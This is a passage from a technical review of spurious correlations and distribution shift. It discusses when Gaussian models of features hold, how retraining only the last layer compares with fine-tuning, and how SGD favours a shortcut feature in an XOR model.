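| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
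| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on the subset. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so the search did more than collect hard cases. The result was weaker but still held when the search and the final test used different families of networks.

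These subsets matter to anyone whose patients fall into them, but they do not prove that a feature changed its relation to the label. Such subsets also occur in the two-feature example without any shift. The second feature points to the wrong label in 2.3% of examples. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 2) raises overall accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7% but lowers accuracy on those examples from 84.1% to 60.0%. Wrong test labels would have a similar effect, since a better model matches them less often, although they could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays. Running the same search on test data from the training distribution would help separate these explanations, because the subsets there should be much smaller if the shift is responsible.

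### Rescaling, reversal or neither

The shifts to the repeated collections, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2, look most like a rescaling, but one of Miller and colleagues' results is evidence against a pure rescaling. They tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without further training. Under a pure rescaling, the source of a classifier's weights makes no difference, so these networks should have fallen on the same line as the rest. They instead formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, which suggests that networks learn many small regularities that are weaker in the new collection. In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to many faint spurious features weakening, and ERM's line still rises. With core and spurious means of 1 and 2 in training, its slope is 0.2 if the spurious mean falls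 to 0, and becomes negative only if that mean falls below −0.5.

Complete reversal seems to be rare across whole test sets, except those built to contain it. The falling lines on Camelyon17 are the best natural candidate, but they occur within single networks, over a limited range, and alongside rising ones. The X-ray subset might be another candidate. The evidence suggests that natural shifts often weaken many features at once and may reverse some of them for some examples, so that the average hides the reversal.

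Neither rescaling nor reversal describes the wide scatter on Camelyon17. Both move the two class means in opposite directions, whereas a hospital that stains its slides differently changes the colour of healthy and cancerous tissue alike. Suppose a stain feature is always 0 in training and 2 in the new hospital, whatever the label. Its weight has no effect on training predictions, so it depends only on the random starting values. With a weight of 1 on a core feature of mean 1 and variance 1, a classifier has 84.1% accuracy in training for any weight on the stain. In the new hospital, its accuracy is still 84.1% if the stain's weight is 0, but 73.9% if it is 0.5 and 57.9% if it is 1. This would explain why networks that differ only in their random seed can be equally accurate in the old hospitals but differ widely in accuracy in the new one. Miller and colleagues also found that strong data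 augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, greatly reduced the scatter without eliminating it. That fits the explanation if the alterations included changes of colour, because the stain's weight would then depend partly on the training data.

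## Whether it matters that the data are Gaussian

Nearly every formula so far assumes that the features follow a bell curve. Pixel brightness, which lies between 0 and 255, does not, and neither does the background of a Waterbirds image, which is either water or land. The accuracy formula from the first section requires only that the score w·x follow a bell curve within each class, and a weighted sum can do so even if its terms do not.

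### Why a weighted sum can look Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian if no single term dominates. Suppose each of 101 features is +1 or −1 and matches the label y with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Each feature has mean 0.2y and variance 0.96. For a classifier that weights the features equally, the Gaussian formula gives an accuracy of Φ(2.05), or 98.0%, and the exact binomial calculation gives 97.9%.

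With a single feature there is nothing to average. If one feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of examples, a classifier that uses it is 95% accurate. The feature has mean 0.9y and variance 0.19, so the formula gives an accuracy of Φ(2.06), or 98.1%, which implies an error rate of 1.9% instead of the true 5%. The first section treated a hundred weak spurious features as equivalent to one strong one, which is exact only if the features are Gaussian.

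The features of an image also depend on each other. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the central limit theorem for weakly dependent features. Its features come from a one-layer generator, which takes weighted sums of independent Gaussian variables and applies a smooth non-linear function to each sum. The scores are close to Gaussian if most pairs of features are weakly correlated, even if small groups are strongly correlated.

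The classifier's weights must also avoid directions in which the dependence builds up. For a generator with random weights and a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, this is the direction that weights all features equally. A disturbance that moves every feature the same way adds up along that direction instead of averaging out.

### Three claims under one name

Gaussian equivalence means that replacing data with Gaussian data that has the same means and covariances leaves a learner's performance unchanged. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate this from two other claims that often go by the same name. One is that the score of a new example is Gaussian. The other is that the learned weights, which vary with the random training sample, are Gaussian.

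The weights are plausibly Gaussian for most smooth losses, because they depend on a sum over all training examples and each example contributes only a little. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume Gaussian weights for part of their theory and know of no counterexample.

Unchanged performance does not require Gaussian scores if squared error is the measure of performance. For fixed weights w, the average squared error is

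E(w·x − y)² = wᵀE[xxᵀ]w − 2w·E[xy] + E[y²]

and only means and covariances appear on the right. Take the single feature that matches the label in 95% of examples. Least squares gives it a weight of 0.9 and an average squared error of 0.19, and the same is true of a Gaussian copy. But the score takes only two values in the original data and follows a bell curve in the copy, and the accuracies are 95% and 98.1%. Gaussian equivalence therefore holds for the squared error and fails for the accuracy of the same classifier.

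When the sample is finite, the weights depend on which examples it contains. Several groups have shown that under squared loss the test error still depends only on means and covariances, provided there are many features and examples. Yaakoubi and colleagues illustrate this with 50 training examples and 30 features whose distributions have two humps. Gaussian data reproduced the test error under squared loss even though the scores were visibly non-Gaussian. When they mixed some absolute error, |w·x − y|, into the loss, Gaussian data no longer reproduced the test error.

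### Evidence that means and covariances are enough

The clearest proofs concern the random features model, which trains a linear predictor on the outputs of a fixed random layer. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, compare each non-linear feature σ(f·g), where g is the input and f a random vector, with the linear Gaussian feature

μ₀ + μ₁(f·g) + μ₂z

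Here z is independent Gaussian noise, μ₀ is the average of σ, μ₁ is the size of its linear part, and μ₂ is the standard deviation of what remains. For ReLU they are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The curved part of the function affects the errors just as independent noise of size μ₂ would. Noise in the features acts much like a ridge penalty, which fits Bombari and Mondelli's finding that random features carry a hidden penalty.

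Hu and Lu prove that both models have the same training and test errors in the limit where the numbers of inputs, features and examples grow in proportion. In simulations with 200 inputs and 600 examples, the errors were already very close. The proof assumes that the inputs are themselves Gaussian, that the label depends on a single direction of the input, and that σ is an odd function. The simulations also matched for ReLU, which is not odd.

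Whether Gaussian equivalence holds depends on how the numbers of features and examples grow with the input dimension. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes a failure for random features when both grow with the square of the input dimension. It proposes a conditional Gaussian model instead, in which the features are Gaussian only once a few other quantities are fixed. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Learning curves for deep structured Gaussian feature models*, list recent theorems that extend the equivalence to random features with many layers.

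For more realistic inputs, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Goldt and colleagues conjecture that their theorem extends to deep generators. They trained small two-layer networks on images from generators trained on CIFAR-10, and their predictions of the test error throughout training, computed from covariances alone, matched the simulations. However, the labels came from another network applied to the generator's hidden variables, not from people.

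Seddik and colleagues (2020) extended the equivalence to the features that neural networks compute from images made by generative adversarial networks, which generate them from random noise. Goldt and colleagues explain that proofs of this type use random matrix theory and cover the test errors of particular learning algorithms, not every function of the score.

Generated pictures are a favourable test of the Gaussian assumption. A generator starts from Gaussian noise, and its output changes only moderately when the noise changes. The features that a second network computes from the picture then also change only moderately with the noise. Photographs need not be related to Gaussian noise in this way.

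Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) provide the evidence closest to the case of a linear probe on a trained network. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, they found that a Gaussian model can reproduce learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples, on a broad range of realistic datasets. This held for random projections, fixed image filters and features learned by multi-layer networks. The result strongly supports using Gaussian features to study a linear classifier on top of a network. It does not settle whether they are adequate for studying distribution shift, because learning curves measure error on the training distribution.

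### When a few features carry the label

The favourable results rely on averaging over many features. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, study what happens when a few features matter individually. In their model, each example is a sum of many independent factors, each with its own direction. The means of a few informative factors depend on the label, and all the other factors are noise. The score of a new example then has the form

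score = y·m + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q + σz

where m is the average margin, e₁ to e_q are the random parts of the q informative factors, and z is a Gaussian variable that collects everything else. The noise factors may have any distribution because their sum is Gaussian anyway. The informative factors keep their own shapes. Mai and Liao prove that accuracy on the training distribution equals accuracy on the Gaussian copy if and only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class.

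They also prove a result about the classifier itself, which matters more for distribution shift. Under squared loss, a classifier trained on the original data has the same error as one trained on the Gaussian copy on any given test set, including one from a shifted distribution. For other losses, this holds only if the informative factors are Gaussian. Even under squared loss, the accuracy formula can be wrong, because the test data need not be Gaussian.

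A variant of the first section's example shows both effects. The core feature is Gaussian with mean y and variance 1. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of examples before the shift and 5% after it. The table gives the results with unlimited training data.

| Training and test data | Loss | Spurious weight / core weight | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
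| Gaussian copy | Squared or logistic | 4.74 | 98.9% | 7.7% |
| Original | Squared | 4.74 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Original | Logistic | 1.47 | 96.0% | 35.2% |

Squared loss gives the same weights on the original data and the Gaussian copy because it uses only means and covariances. Logistic loss adapts to the two-valued feature. A feature that matches the label in 95% of examples can shift the odds by at most a factor of 19, whereas an unusually large value of a Gaussian feature would shift them much more. The Gaussian copy correctly predicts a collapse under either loss, but under logistic loss it overstates the collapse by more than 27 percentage points.

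Earlier work proved that squared loss is optimal for high-dimensional Gaussian classes, and Mai and Liao show that this can fail for other data. In a simulation with 200 features and 800 examples, one of the two informative factors took only two values. Logistic loss beat squared loss on these data, even when each had its best ridge penalty, but it did not on the Gaussian copy.

### Tests on clothing and digits

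Mai and Liao checked their predictions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, by fitting a Gaussian to each class and training on 512 examples. For coats against sandals, whose main directions of variation are strongly skewed, accuracy on the Gaussian copy differed from accuracy on the images for all three losses they tried. But a classifier trained on the copy with squared loss did practically as well on real images as one trained on real images, which was not true for logistic loss or squared hinge loss. For dresses against sneakers, whose main directions are close to Gaussian, the copy matched the images much better under every loss.

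This is the predicted pattern, even though the theorem assumes symmetric factors and the factors for coats and sandals are skewed. But two pairs of classes picked as illustrations cannot show how often the features of natural images are close enough to Gaussian.

Yaakoubi and colleagues classified MNIST digits from their pixels, with 3s and 6s in one class and 4s and 7s in the other. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave substantially different test performance from the real digits. A prediction that assumed Gaussian scores was also inaccurate. Their own formula, which keeps the true distribution of x along the average learned weights and adds Gaussian noise, closely matched the measured performance. Its derivation depends on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, so this match is also useful evidence for the formula.

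The failure may be due more to how the classes were built than to handwriting itself. Each class contains two digits, so the scores within it could easily have two peaks. A finer mixture, with one Gaussian per digit, might have worked better. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, after merging the ten classes into two. They trained a small convolutional network on either two Gaussians or ten, one for each original class, and tested it on real images. The two versions did equally well early in training, but the one trained on ten Gaussians did better by the end.

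The same choice arises with spurious correlations. In the Waterbirds dataset, some landbirds appear on land and others on water, and a single Gaussian for all landbirds merges the two groups. The four-group model of Sagawa and colleagues avoids this by using one Gaussian per group. The two-valued feature in the table above is that model's spurious feature with its variance set to zero. Replacing each class by one Gaussian can therefore fail even when the data are exactly Gaussian within each group.

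### Means first, finer structure later

The results so far concern linear classifiers or small networks. Refinetti and colleagues studied how much of an image dataset a deep network uses by training networks on copies of CIFAR-10 and testing them on the real images. In the simplest copy, each class was a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real class. Ten generative adversarial networks, one per class, produced another copy, and a diffusion model produced the most realistic one. The networks started from the same initial weights each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the training images or from random variation in their order and augmentation.

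| Training images | Steps for which an 18-layer residual network matches one trained on real images |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | About 50 |
| Generative adversarial networks | About 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | About 2,000 |

At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover only about an eighth of the training set. In that time, the network learns nothing useful from CIFAR-10 beyond what the class means and covariances contain. The order was the same for other architectures, including a vision transformer, and for a residual network pretrained on a large photograph collection.

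Refinetti and colleagues explain the order exactly for a single artificial neuron. The two classes in its training data are uniform rectangles in two of the input dimensions, and the other dimensions are noise. The weights first point along the difference between the class means, then turn towards Σ⁻¹μ, the linear discriminant from the first section. Finally, fourth-order statistics, which are zero for Gaussian data once the covariance is accounted for, push the weights towards the boundary that separates the rectangles perfectly. A theory that assumes Gaussian data predicts the test error accurately at the start of training but not later. The neuron also behaved as if the data were Gaussian when the training sample was small, so Gaussian equivalence can hold for a small dataset and fail for a larger one from the same source.

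Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones. Gaussian samples fitted to CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs, but early in training the networks assigned many of them to the right class. Their accuracy on these samples later fell, often ending up below chance. It declined little on MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits.

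In another test, they altered real images from one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of a second class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the altered images to the second class, compared with 10% for guessing. The network's size made very little difference.

For text, Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of short word sequences play the same role as means and covariances. They tested language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or pairs of tokens. The loss on this text fell during the first few hundred training steps and then rose, as with images. Later it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

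These experiments show that a fully trained network relies on more than the means and covariances of pixels. But the models in the earlier sections mostly describe the features in a network's last layer, which can be nearly Gaussian within each group even when the pixels are strongly non-Gaussian. The learning curves of Loureiro and colleagues are therefore more relevant to those models than the 50-step limit.

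### What this means for the earlier results

The direction of the main result in the first section does not depend on the data being Gaussian. ERM with squared loss learns weights proportional to (1, 2) from any data with the same means and covariances as that example. With w = (1, 2), the margin y(w·x) has mean 5 and variance 5 in training, and mean −3 and variance 5 after the spurious feature reverses. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, gives the following bounds.

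| | Gaussian data | Any data with the same means and covariances |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, in training | 98.7% | At least 83.3% |
| ERM, after reversal | 9.0% | At most 35.7% |
| Invariant predictor | 84.1% | At least 50% |

So ERM must collapse, and it must do worse than the invariant predictor after the reversal. But the precise figures could be far off.

Several other results use only means and covariances. Subspace recovery finds the spurious directions from them, and the argument that a norm penalty favours large-variance directions uses only the covariance matrix. Bombari and Mondelli's measure of reliance on spurious features is a covariance under squared loss, so their formula probably holds well beyond the Gaussian data they proved it for. When the spurious variances are equal, the number of environments IRM needs comes from comparing means, at least under squared loss.

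The linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift is a less clear case. Rescaling the features gives a straight line on the probit scale only if the scores are Gaussian, so Miller and colleagues' close fits suggest that their models' scores are not far from Gaussian. This evidence is weak because other bell-shaped distributions would give nearly the same line over most of the range.

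Results about max-margin classifiers depend more on the data's distribution, because the tails of the core feature's distribution determine how many examples have small margins. Sagawa and colleagues' argument about the weight norm needed to memorise exceptions does not require Gaussian tails, though the numerical conditions in their theorem do. The large gap between the amounts of data needed for ordinary and robust accuracy also depends on the distribution, since it disappeared for two-valued features once the classifier could round them.

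Gaussian models are least reliable as a guide to which loss to use. With unlimited Gaussian data, squared and logistic loss give the same classifier, so the model can't be used to choose between them. In the table with the two-valued spurious feature, the classifier trained with logistic loss relied on that feature much less than the one trained with squared loss. But squared loss does better on the linear task of Puli and colleagues, which has a fully informative core feature.

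## Features given in advance and features learned

The linear models also assume that the core and spurious features are given as inputs, either separately or mixed by a linear map. A deep network receives pixels or words and has to build its own features. Its last layer is usually linear, so its score is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector that the earlier layers compute and w contains the last layer's weights. If φ stays fixed while w changes, the network is a linear classifier on φ(x). The earlier analysis can then apply, provided that φ(x) contains the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use.

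### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used a method they call deep feature reweighting to test what φ contains. They train a network by ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small held-out dataset with equal-sized groups. The other layers don't change, so any improvement must come from features the network already had.

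| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Refitted, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Refitted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting does about as well as group DRO, but needs group labels only for the held-out data rather than the whole training set. The Gaussian model predicts the fall in average accuracy for a classifier that stops using a useful spurious feature.

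Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
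| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed, so its reliance on the background came from how it weighted the features it had learned.

In the same experiments, the network's score for a composite image was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. The two-block linear model, which has separate core and spurious blocks, has exactly this property, but a deep network need not, because its earlier layers could combine bird and background in any way. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the main argument for the method as the claim that ERM learns features both well and independently. The additive scores support the claim that it learns them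 independently.

The Waterbirds networks had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds. Another test, without this advantage, used images made of two small pictures stacked vertically. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom picture was the core feature, and it came in three versions: a harder pair of digits, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck. When the two pictures always matched in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting the last layer still gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. When the pictures matched in 99% or 95% of training images, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three versions.

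### Where good features come from

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same refitting step to measure the quality of learned features. If one training method produces better features than another, its network should still perform better after the last layer of both networks is replaced.

On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. Refitting the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. On six datasets of images and text, no method designed to protect the worst group beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite photographs, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images. So group DRO seems to work mainly by choosing better weights for the last layer, the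 part of the network that the linear models describe.

The weight penalty behaved similarly. Before refitting, ERM without a penalty had a worst-group accuracy on CelebA about 5 points below the best setting, but after refitting it had the highest of all. This supports analysing the penalty as acting on given features. It doesn't support the ridge model's prediction about the direction of the effect, since adding some penalty made ERM rely less on the spurious feature here.

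The choice of network and pretraining data mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 networks on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with average accuracy after refitting, but the relation was much looser before it. ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with only ERM and a new last layer. Networks trained from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and satellite photographs.

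These results complicate the claim that ERM learns the core features. A pretrained 50-layer network that had not been trained on the Waterbirds training set reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after ordinary training on that set. For the large ConvNeXt network, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. ERM on Waterbirds therefore added very little to the pretrained features, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the dataset as the main measure of feature learning. On the other image datasets, training improved the features of every network they tried.

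### Several environments and one unseen

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about the multi-environment datasets in DomainBed. They trained a 50-layer network by ERM on all environments but one, froze its features and then fitted the last layer on data from every environment, including the one held out. They call this "cheating" because the held-out data would not normally be available. They used different images for fitting and testing.

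The cheating classifier beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a network with every layer also trained on the held-out environment, though it was about 5 points behind on a few environments. Features straight from pretraining, without ERM on the other environments, did much worse, so ERM had improved the features here, unlike on Waterbirds.

The result locates the problem in the last layer, but finding a good linear classifier took labelled data from the new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need such data. It whitens each environment's features separately and requires that the environment's mean have no effect on the prediction. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household objects in four styles, the method beat ERM by about 3 points in each style. It had no consistent advantage on the VLCS dataset.

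In their theory, the method provably finds the best worst-case predictor once there are at least as many environments as directions in which their means vary, which is nearly the same threshold as for IRM. With fewer environments, the error shrinks gradually as more are added, and it depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance of the means divided by the largest variance in any direction. If the means vary with variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in 99 others, the rank is 100 but the effective rank is only 1.99. The pessimistic thresholds in the section on environments may therefore overstate how many environments are needed when most of the variation lies in a few directions.

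IRM also did better relative to ERM when the features were frozen. It scored 60.9% to ERM's 57.6% on the clipart images of DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in six styles, whereas in full networks it had done much worse than ERM on some of these styles. This suggests that IRM struggled partly because deep networks are hard to optimise. However, the result is weak evidence that invariance itself helps, because ERM with environments weighted by size scored 61.0%.

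### When a new last layer is not enough

The example of cars and trucks shows the most basic limit. If a simpler feature predicts every training label, the network may never learn a usable core feature, and changing the last layer cannot add one.

A feature can also be present but weak. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, the standard 50-layer network classifies it by shape in only 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting the network's last layer on images whose textures had been replaced by those of paintings. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

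Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network may compute an attribute in an early layer and discard it before the last. They selected features from all layers and fitted the classifier on those, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Their method still uses a linear classifier, but its success weakens the case for studying only the last layer's features.

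On chest X-rays, refitting rarely helped, apparently because the original network already weighted its features well. All of these methods also require someone to know the spurious feature to collect balanced data.

### Fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network

Refitting keeps φ fixed, but fine-tuning, the more common way to use a pretrained network, changes φ and the last layer together. A model whose features are given in advance therefore cannot describe fine-tuning. A two-layer linear network is the smallest model that can. Its output is v·Bx, where the matrix B turns the input x into features and the vector v, called the head, weights them.

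*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the head v. The network's error on a training example x is r = y − v·Bx, and under squared loss a gradient step adds a multiple of r·vxᵀ to B. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵀu is zero and Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts the features only in directions that occur in the training data. The network uses the same head in every direction, but training fits it only to the adjusted features.

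For example, suppose the true function is 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂ and pretraining has produced a single feature, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. This feature is perfect because multiplying it by 0.75 gives the true function. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing sets the head to 0.75 and recovers the function exactly. In fine-tuning, the head v and the feature's first weight b change together. With very small steps, v² − b² stays constant, and training stops when vb = 0.6. The outcome depends on where the head starts:

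| Method | Starting head | Final head | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Any | 0.75 | 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂ |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 0.60 | 0.6x₁ + 0.36x₂ |
| Fine-tuning | −1 | −0.90 | 0.6x₁ − 0.54x₂ |
| Fine-tuning | 0.75, from linear probing | 0.75 | 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂ |

All four fit the training data perfectly. In the third row, the effect of x₂ has the wrong sign, because fine-tuning made b negative to suit the head and left the other weight positive.

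Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for training data that span only part of the input space. Fine-tuning from a random or zero head has a positive error outside that part throughout training, so stopping early does not eliminate it. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on the training distribution because it can correct them there. Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to fit the head first and then fine-tune everything. Their proof that this avoids the damage covers only perfect features.

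The harm in this model comes from directions that the training data did not cover, as with the stain feature in the discussion of hospital slides. No feature reverses, and the theorem does not require Gaussian data.

### Ten shifts

The experiments used networks pretrained on large image collections. The table gives accuracy after the shift, with the four shifted versions of ImageNet averaged.

| Training data and shift | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
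|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL, similar classes from another source | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replication | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of each class | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17, new subtypes of each animal | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
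| ImageNet, four shifts | 48.1% | 58.1% | About 60.6% |
| Average over all ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

On the training distributions, average accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for probing, and 85.7% for the combination. After the shift, fine-tuning beat probing only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Both are close replications of the training data, where the theory predicts that fine-tuning will do better.

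Three of the ten shifts account for most of probing's average advantage. One of them is DomainNet, where probing was also more accurate before the shift (89.4% against 84.5%), so it doesn't show the predicted trade-off. The two-step method's results are more convincing, since it matched or beat both alternatives almost everywhere with about the same compute.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted images. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, whereas in the linear model the features of an input perpendicular to the training data would not move at all. Fitting the head first made both distances roughly 20 times smaller, which better supports the part of the theory that attributes feature movement to the starting head. Even when they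 used accuracy on shifted data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing.

Deep feature reweighting fine-tunes first and still gets good results. This is compatible with these findings because it fits the new last layer to held-out data from every group, so that layer can adapt to whatever fine-tuning did to the features. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, neither method trains on the shifted data.

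### What a deep linear network forgets

*Features are fate* (2024) uses linear networks of any depth to study transfer from a source task to a target task. The initial weights are close to zero, so the source task determines the features. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

In the two-layer case, with one output and weights that start near zero, gradient descent keeps BBᵀ almost equal to vvᵀ. Every hidden unit then computes a multiple of the same weighted sum, the one that solves the source task. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the target task's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the source task's, a probe on these features can explain at most 36% of the target's variance.

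For the first section's worked example, this gives a prediction that is wrong for real networks. Every hidden unit would compute a multiple of x₁ + 2x₂, so no new last layer could separate the core feature from the spurious one, and worst-group accuracy would stay at 9.0% or below. But refitting the last layer worked on the stacked pictures whenever there were a few exceptions, and sometimes when there were none, so real networks evidently keep more than the training task needs. *Features are fate* acknowledges that linear networks can represent only affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant), and so may miss aspects of transfer that depend on depth or non-linearity.

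### A core feature that has to be built

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a network that must construct its core feature in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (June 2026). Every input consists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they agree. The third number, x₃, equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

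Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label, and both have mean zero in each class. The core block therefore has zero separability in the first section's formula, and the best linear classifier on these inputs uses only x₃. If −x₁x₂ were given as a feature, the problem would become the square from the section on model size, where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature and gradient descent makes no errors on exceptions. The same data can thus lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether the core feature is given or learned.

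The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with an output weight a and input weights w. Four such units are enough to compute the label exactly. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the logistic loss, with small starting weights and a fresh batch of examples at every step. It goes through three stages:

1. Very briefly, the weight on x₃ in each unit comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
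2. The weight on x₃ then grows exponentially. The first steps already push it in a useful direction, because x₃ correlates with the label. A unit can learn the core signal only to the extent that it already happens to lean towards the right combination of x₁ and x₂, and in d dimensions a random lean is tiny. Both grow by a similar factor per step, but the signal starts behind by a factor of about √d.
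3. For most of training, examples where x₃ is right have large positive margins, so their gradients nearly vanish. Examples where x₃ is wrong have equally large negative margins and strong gradients, but there are too few of them. The growth of the signal is now suppressed exponentially.

The theorem applies when exceptions are so rare that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% where x₃ agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees, even after as many training steps as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a spurious feature.

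Refitting the last layer would not fix this network. On a typical input, the sign of x₃ alone decides which units are active, and each active unit is a linear function of the input. So with x₃ and the noise fixed, a new last layer could get at most three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ right.

The outcome can differ when the share of exceptions is constant. In simulations with a large enough λ, the weight on x₃ first grew and then shrank, and some units learned the core signal. The network never lost the spurious feature and ended up with separate groups of units for the two features, as deep feature reweighting requires. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on stacked images fit this pattern fairly well, since the core feature was always recoverable with 1% or 5% exceptions and sometimes lost with none.

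LaBonte and Muthukumar support the simulations with a calculation for one idealised unit. The weight on x₃ settles at √γ, where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the core signal then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ

If the signal starts at 0.001, it overtakes the spurious weight at a time of about 18 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 84 when 1% are, and 571 when 0.1% are. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Learning slows as exceptions become rarer, but these figures are not forecasts for a whole network. In one simulated run with ten units and 10% exceptions, the signal remained strongly suppressed.

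LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the proof covers only two-layer networks trained on fresh data at every step, with inputs of +1 and −1, not Gaussian ones. They add that it assumes one core and one spurious feature, whereas real data may have many that compete.

### Sparsity as a default

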